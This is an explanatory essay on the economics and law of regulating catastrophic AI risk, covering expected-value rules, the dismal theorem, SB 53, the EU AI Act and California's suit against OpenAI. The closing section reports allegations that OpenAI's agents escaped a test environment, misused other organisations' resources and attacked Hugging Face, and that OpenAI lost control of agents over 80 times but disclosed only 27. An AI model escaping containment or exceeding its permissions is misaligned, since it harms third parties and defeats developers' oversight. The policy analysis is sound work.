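A regulator who can't choose between the options might do better to wait for more evidence. Suppose a new AI model would bring $100 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $1 trillion of damage if it is dangerous, and nobody could recall it after release. If the chance that it is dangerous is 5 per cent, releasing it now has an expected value of $45 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But if a year of study would reveal whether it is safe, and the delay would cost a tenth of the benefits, waiting has an expected value of $85.5 billion. The extra $40.5 billion comes from being able to cancel the release if the model is dangerous. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting would reduce the expected value by $9.5 billion.

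Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should switch when:

Extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (later output lost and damage suffered)

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which disaster would then strike, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent and *η* is 50 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Every quiet year is mildly reassuring, so after twenty years *μ* has fallen to about 8 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Their formula gives these shares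 of sectors that should be using the new one:

| Years from now | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second, even though the second technology is better. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4 per cent, barely above the faster growth rate, so the distant future counts for so much that a few decades of delay hardly matter.

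These dates are a poor guide to AI policy. The two technologies start out equally good in the example, so delaying early loses almost nothing. The dates also depend on a probability that Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling the median risk of about 10 per cent in a survey of AI experts. If *μ* starts at 1 per cent and the other inputs for the slower technology stay the same, every sector should switch within about nine years. The model still shows that even a risk-neutral government has a reason to go slowly if time will reveal the danger and mistakes are permanent.

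Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns just by waiting. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption can be better if regulation prevents misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include learning from both waiting and use. Expanding a technology reveals more about it but may do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the gains. Their solution is a cap on how far a company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

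They prove that this cap gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns. The company in their model gains more than the public from success or suffers less from harm, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, the public benefits too. The regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the best guarantee came from a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments.

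Governments could apply these ideas through regulatory sandboxes, which allow limited use of a technology under supervision. Acemoglu and Lensman would let low-risk sectors use AI freely and make high-risk ones wait until a set date. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a rule closer to the invented testing rule. The regulator would either release an algorithm at once or test it in a sandbox and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

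### Which step is harder to undo?

Waiting can mean delaying an AI model or delaying the rule that would restrict it. The argument for keeping options open supports whichever delay is easier to reverse.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but people may have come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if there is evidence that they harm learning.

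Governments can repeal a rule much more easily, just as OMB withdrew its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. But a rule's effects can be permanent. If a rule delays an AI-discovered cure by a year, repealing it can't bring back the people who died of the disease in that year. Companies that have already paid to comply may also lobby to keep a rule that shuts out new competitors.

Failing to regulate seems harder to undo than a rule that delays each model by a few weeks and expires unless the legislature renews it. This is much less clear for a ten-year ban, because the losses from delay grow every year and include lives.

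### The dismal theorem

So far the worst case has had a definite size. For cases where it doesn't, the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the tail of possible losses is heavy enough, the expected loss has no finite value, and neither does the amount a society should give up to reduce it.

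The earlier curve for epidemics also gave infinite expected deaths without an upper limit, but researchers had fitted its heavy tail to data. Weitzman's more surprising result is that a heavy tail can come from ignorance alone. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If analysts know the curve's width, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the average is one in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the width from about ten observations, they should put that chance at roughly one in 3,700. More data reduce the difference, but no finite amount makes the far tail as thin as the bell curve's.

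The argument also depends on the usual formulas for the value of money, in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Far enough into Weitzman's tail, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks. Each worse outcome then adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman knew that analysts could remove the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, and he did so himself, setting the minimum from a figure like the value of a statistical life. If avoiding the end of civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is 1 per cent of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1 per cent. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

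William Nordhaus, who built the first economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) adds that the usual formulas give absurd results when consumption is near zero. For example, a society that followed them would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20.

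Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have a heavy enough tail, using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst collapses. With a tail like theirs, the theorem would hold only if the value of an extra dollar rose at least sixteenfold each time a person's income halved. OMB's 2023 guidance assumed it would rise about 2.6-fold. The evidence on climate change is more mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of climate damage from three common models and found that two did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. Previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

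His most useful objection for a regulator is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they shouldn't affect how much a government spends, however bad they are. The invented AI rule would reduce the risk, but if the expected loss is infinite, halving it leaves it infinite, so the calculation can't show whether the rule is better than nothing.

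Nordhaus still thought the theorem was a good reason to watch for extreme events, and listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities. His evidence from past collapses is of little help for AI, because none of them involved AI. But the expected loss is finite if the worst case is the death of everyone alive and each death has a finite value. The analyst must then choose again between $1 trillion and $3,400 trillion, or a still larger figure that includes other countries and future generations.

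### Options that hold up across many models

An analyst can look for a policy that works acceptably under most sets of assumptions instead of choosing one set. Farber recommends Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. They then redesign the policy to deal with those failures and run it again.

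A small version for the testing rule combines three chances of catastrophe, three sizes of loss and two levels of effectiveness, for a total of 18 cases. The $100 trillion loss represents the attack in earlier examples that kills ten million people.

| Yearly chance | $1 trillion loss | $100 trillion loss | $3,400 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Fails | Fails | Passes only if it removes 50% of the risk |
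| 1 in 1,000 | Fails | Passes even if it removes only 5% | Passes even if it removes only 5% |
| 1 in 50 | Passes only if it removes 50% of the risk | Passes even if it removes only 5% | Passes even if it removes only 5% |

The rule passes in ten of the 18 cases, but reading this as a 56 per cent chance of success would bring back the assumption that all the cases are equally probable. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the rule passes only if the risk is high and the tests are effective, so the analyst should look for a cheaper version. If testing only the few most capable models cost $200 million a year and still removed 40 per cent of the risk, the break-even chance for a $1 trillion loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.05 per cent, and the rule would pass at a risk of one in 1,000. The regulator could extend testing to other models if the first results were alarming.

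Another way to find a robust option is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If the chance is between zero and 2 per cent, the maximum regret is $2 billion for adopting the original rule and $8 billion for rejecting it, so this method favours adopting it.

The table below applies each method to the original $2 billion rule, first for a $1 trillion loss and then for the death of every American. The second event is much less likely, so its probability range stops at one in 10,000 a year.

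| Method | $1 trillion loss, chance up to 2% | 340 million deaths, chance up to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | Undecided | Undecided |
| Maximin, applied to outcomes | Reject | Reject |
| Maximin, applied to expected losses | Adopt | Adopt |
| Every chance in the range equally likely | Adopt | Adopt |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, from one in a million | Reject | Adopt |
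| Weighted best and worst cases | Adopt if the worst case gets over 20% of the weight | Adopt if it gets over 1.2% |
| Least regret | Adopt | Adopt |

For the larger catastrophe, every method that gives a clear result supports the rule, except the literal form of maximin, which ignores any reduction in probability. But if testing delayed useful AI enough to raise the cost to $200 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of American GDP, the rule would fail under every method in the table, in both columns.

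## How AI laws were written without an estimate of the odds

Most of the decision rules in the last section need at least a range for the probability of a catastrophe. The politicians who wrote the first laws on frontier AI had no agreed range, and they left probability out of the definitions. They set how much harm counts as catastrophic, described its likelihood with words such as "foreseeable", and decided which companies had to comply based on the computing power used to train their models.

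### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere doesn't count.

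The casualty and property thresholds don't match at the usual value of a statistical life. At $10 million per death, 51 deaths are a loss of $510 million, about half the property threshold. A serious injury also counts as much as a death toward the casualty threshold. That threshold changed as the bill went through the legislature, from more than 100 people in an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee to more than 50 in a later analysis by the same committee.

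The definition also puts events of very different sizes into one category. The $1 billion testing rule in the opening section broke even at a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people. If the rule instead removed a tenth of the risk of a $1 billion accident, there would have to be ten such accidents a year for it to break even.

The casualty threshold is close to one used in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The median expert's forecast there implies about a 4 per cent chance each year of an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If every such event killed just 51 people, the expected loss would be only $20 million a year. That would justify some paperwork, but anything more expensive would have to be justified by the risk of much larger disasters.

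New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the RAISE Act's liability standard as narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. The same numbers appear in a federal bill that House members drafted in June 2026, according to Roll Call.

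The EU's AI Act has no casualty figure. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", meaning a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Elsewhere the act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to an expected loss. The EU left developers to supply the probability. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the European Commission published in July 2025, they estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

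In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had pitched a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the report and says that Anthropic confirmed the draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

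| | Models or companies covered | Harm that counts | Likelihood | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Significant impact, with no figure | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" | Duties apply; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
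| Anthropic's draft | In its June framework, over 10^25 operations plus high AI revenue or research spending | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent | Not introduced when reported |

A high threshold can also protect developers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. If AI losses are heavy-tailed, the bill would exempt developers from liability for most of the expected harm.

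### Words and computing power in place of probabilities

The word closest to a probability in SB 53 is "material". Suppose a developer believes there is a one in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the law's threshold of 50, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether the risk is material. SB 53 also doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Large developers must publish their own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave reactor owners a number in its safety goals, so they can at least calculate whether they meet it.

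The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft is stricter, and it could exclude the risks with the largest expected losses. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of helping to kill ten million people in the next decade, the expected loss would be $1 trillion, but few people would call the danger imminent. A model about to injure 51 people would meet the standard, yet an order blocking it would fail a cost-benefit test if it cost users $2 billion, even if the injuries were certain.

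The strict wording makes sense because an official who could block a product over a remote possibility could block almost anything. But the government would then need another way to deal with large, uncertain risks, and the draft relies on independent evaluators for this. They would register with the Commerce Department, assess the companies periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, so an evaluator would still have some reason to please its customers.

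The amount of computing power used in training determines which developers are covered. It is an even weaker substitute for a probability, but a company can calculate it before training starts. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of that. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the framework behind its draft that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it doesn't have to review the figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

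### What official assessments put a price on

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission estimated that a company supplying an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission put the total compliance cost at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

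There was no comparable total for the benefits, such as fewer violations of people's rights. A break-even calculation would have been easy. For example, if a tool for screening job applicants handled 10,000 applications over its life, the supplier's costs would be about €1 per application, and readers could have judged whether protection against unfair rejection was worth that much.

Even the cost was disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used figures from the Commission's supporting study to estimate that the act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the study replied that its highest figures applied only to companies starting with no compliance measures, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

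The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations, after ChatGPT came out, and the Commission did not redo its assessment. So the official figures cover tools such as those used in hiring and lending, whose harm researchers can often measure, but not the part of the act that deals with catastrophes.

California's experience was similar. In 2024 the state's privacy agency assessed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It estimated benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year and $66 billion in the tenth, but these were savings from reduced cybercrime, for which there are records of past losses. The agency described the benefits of fairer automated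 decisions without putting a figure on them.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules on automated decisions after businesses objected. The change cut the rules' estimated first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million. Without a figure for the rules' benefits, nobody could calculate whether the savings were larger than the benefits lost.

California requires this kind of assessment when an agency writes a rule with an economic impact of more than $50 million. It doesn't require one for laws passed by the legislature, such as SB 53. In its findings for that law, the legislature said only that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks from AI.

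### Why White House review rarely reaches AI catastrophes

Federal review has the same gap. Circular A-4 applies to agencies, so a bill in Congress gets no such analysis unless an agency later writes rules under it. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that for catastrophic risks the procedure is a bigger obstacle than the method. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, examines a rule's costs and benefits only after an agency proposes it, so a risk that no agency has proposed to regulate gets no review.

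This would do little harm if agencies regulated everything they could, because OIRA would only need to stop the bad rules. Some economists believe agencies do this because officials want larger budgets and more power. Livermore thinks that is a caricature. To issue a rule, an agency must gather data, take public comments, get through White House review and defend the rule in court. It can avoid nearly all of this by doing nothing, and courts hardly ever order an agency to act.

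Livermore gives further reasons why agencies neglect catastrophes in particular. Most of the people a global disaster would harm can't vote in the country that might prevent it, because they live elsewhere or haven't been born. People are also bad at thinking about small probabilities that accumulate. A one-in-a-million yearly risk is negligible over a four-year presidency, but it adds up to about 5 per cent over 50,000 years.

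Livermore wrote in 2022 that no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency has on pollution. Authority over pandemics was split among too many agencies, while for AI it was hard to identify even a default agency. Anthropic's draft would partly fill this gap by giving the Commerce Department the evaluators' reports and a role in acting on them.

His remedy is for OIRA to lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and look for measures that pass a cost-benefit test, including research funding and new laws. OIRA has urged agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent them a dozen public letters, one of which helped bring about the labelling of trans fats in food. OIRA would need more staff for the reviews, and for AI it would also lack an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But it could publish break-even figures for the main proposals,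 which would at least subject a decision to do nothing to the same analysis as a decision to regulate.

### The argument over evidence

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Newsom objected that small models might be as dangerous as large ones. He agreed that the state had to act before a major catastrophe, but would not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

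The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts published in January 2025, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures they adopt early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance so fast that they have no time to prepare.

People who want proof of harm before imposing costly duties have a reasonable case. The costs of a rule are certain and begin at once, while anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to justify almost any rule. Large companies can also absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. Some people also ask for evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine. SB 53 partly meets this demand by not counting harm from information that is already publicly available.

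Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours inaction. They point out that tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research on smoking. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models and lose money if it leads to regulation.

The arithmetic supports regulating against rare catastrophes before one happens. If the yearly risk of an attack that kills ten million people is one in 1,000, there is a 97 per cent chance that 30 years will pass without one. A government that waited for an attack would probably go without the $1 billion testing rule for those 30 years, even though the rule has a net benefit of $9 billion a year at that level of risk.

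The experts whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto took a position between the two. In their June 2025 report, they count simulations, tests and the history of other industries as evidence alongside observed harm. They remark that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. That is true, but knowing how much damage a bomb would do tells us very little about the chance of a nuclear war, and AI regulators have no estimate of the chance of harm.

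Asking for evidence is reasonable if it could be gathered before a catastrophe, such as a trial of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory or a record of failed safeguards. Requiring evidence of mass casualties before acting rules out any action to prevent the first disaster.

### Cheap duties that produce data

SB 53 is largely an attempt to collect such evidence. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office, by default every three months, summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymous summary of the incidents each year. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, and the EU's Code of Practice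 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

A reporting duty can be justified without knowing the risk. The $2 billion testing rule from the last section gains $8 billion a year if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, and loses $2 billion a year if it is close to zero. A regulator who gives the higher figure a one-in-ten chance of being right should reject the rule, because it loses $1 billion a year on average. But if the regulator could find out which figure is right, and adopted the rule only if the higher one was, the average gain would be $800 million a year. A reporting duty that costs $10 million a year therefore covers its cost if there is at least a one-in-80 chance that the reports will show which figure is right.

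This works only if developers report the right events, and SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the last category, which lawyers could dispute.

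The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor programme covers near misses. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how many tasks their models carried out, so the state won't be able to calculate a rate of incidents per task.

Incident reporting can't help if the first serious incident is the catastrophe. It can also become a substitute for action unless someone decides in advance what the reports would have to show to trigger stricter rules. But it is still much easier to defend than an expensive duty that depends on one forecaster's estimate.

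### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and alleges that OpenAI tested, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous.

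Both descriptions could be correct. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a case about a man trapped in a phone booth when a drunk driver hit it, California's supreme court held that a harm can be foreseeable without being more likely than not, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take the possibility into account. A car had already hit a booth at the same spot, which helped the injured man's case.

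Judges sometimes also use a test that Learned Hand, a federal judge, set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, if a break-in would do $20 million of damage, skipping $1 million of better isolation for the test environment was careless only when the chance of a break-in was above 5 per cent. This is a cost-benefit analysis, but courts seldom put numbers in it.

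Both of these concern negligence, whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Foreseeability may therefore matter less than in an ordinary accident case. For instance, the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends mainly on what the company said about its safeguards and whether those statements were true.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. The complaint alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists cases at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia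 Foundation, among others. But the complaint says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. Incidents that nobody had noticed by July are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected then, though they make the next attack much easier to foresee.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The first point may help show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors. But if those competitors had identified the problem before July, it would be harder to argue that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

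The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, an analyst who relied on public disclosures would have counted only about a third of the incidents.

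Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends largely on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, and about $3.5 million if each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were one. It would be far higher if the court counted every person whom OpenAI had misled.

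The suit could discourage other companies from looking for incidents, because a figure OpenAI gave the attorney general appeared in the complaint against it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption doesn't stop the state from acting on them. Laboratories that handle pathogens have the same incentive to keep quiet. A court could reduce the problem by penalising misleading statements and ignored warnings more heavily than the incidents themselves.

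If the court accepts that warning signs made the attack foreseeable, developers will find it harder to argue that a harm falls outside SB 53 just because it has never happened. They could still argue that a particular risk isn't "material". The Hugging Face case is unlikely to settle what that word means for a catastrophe, because the attackers gained access to only five customer datasets.
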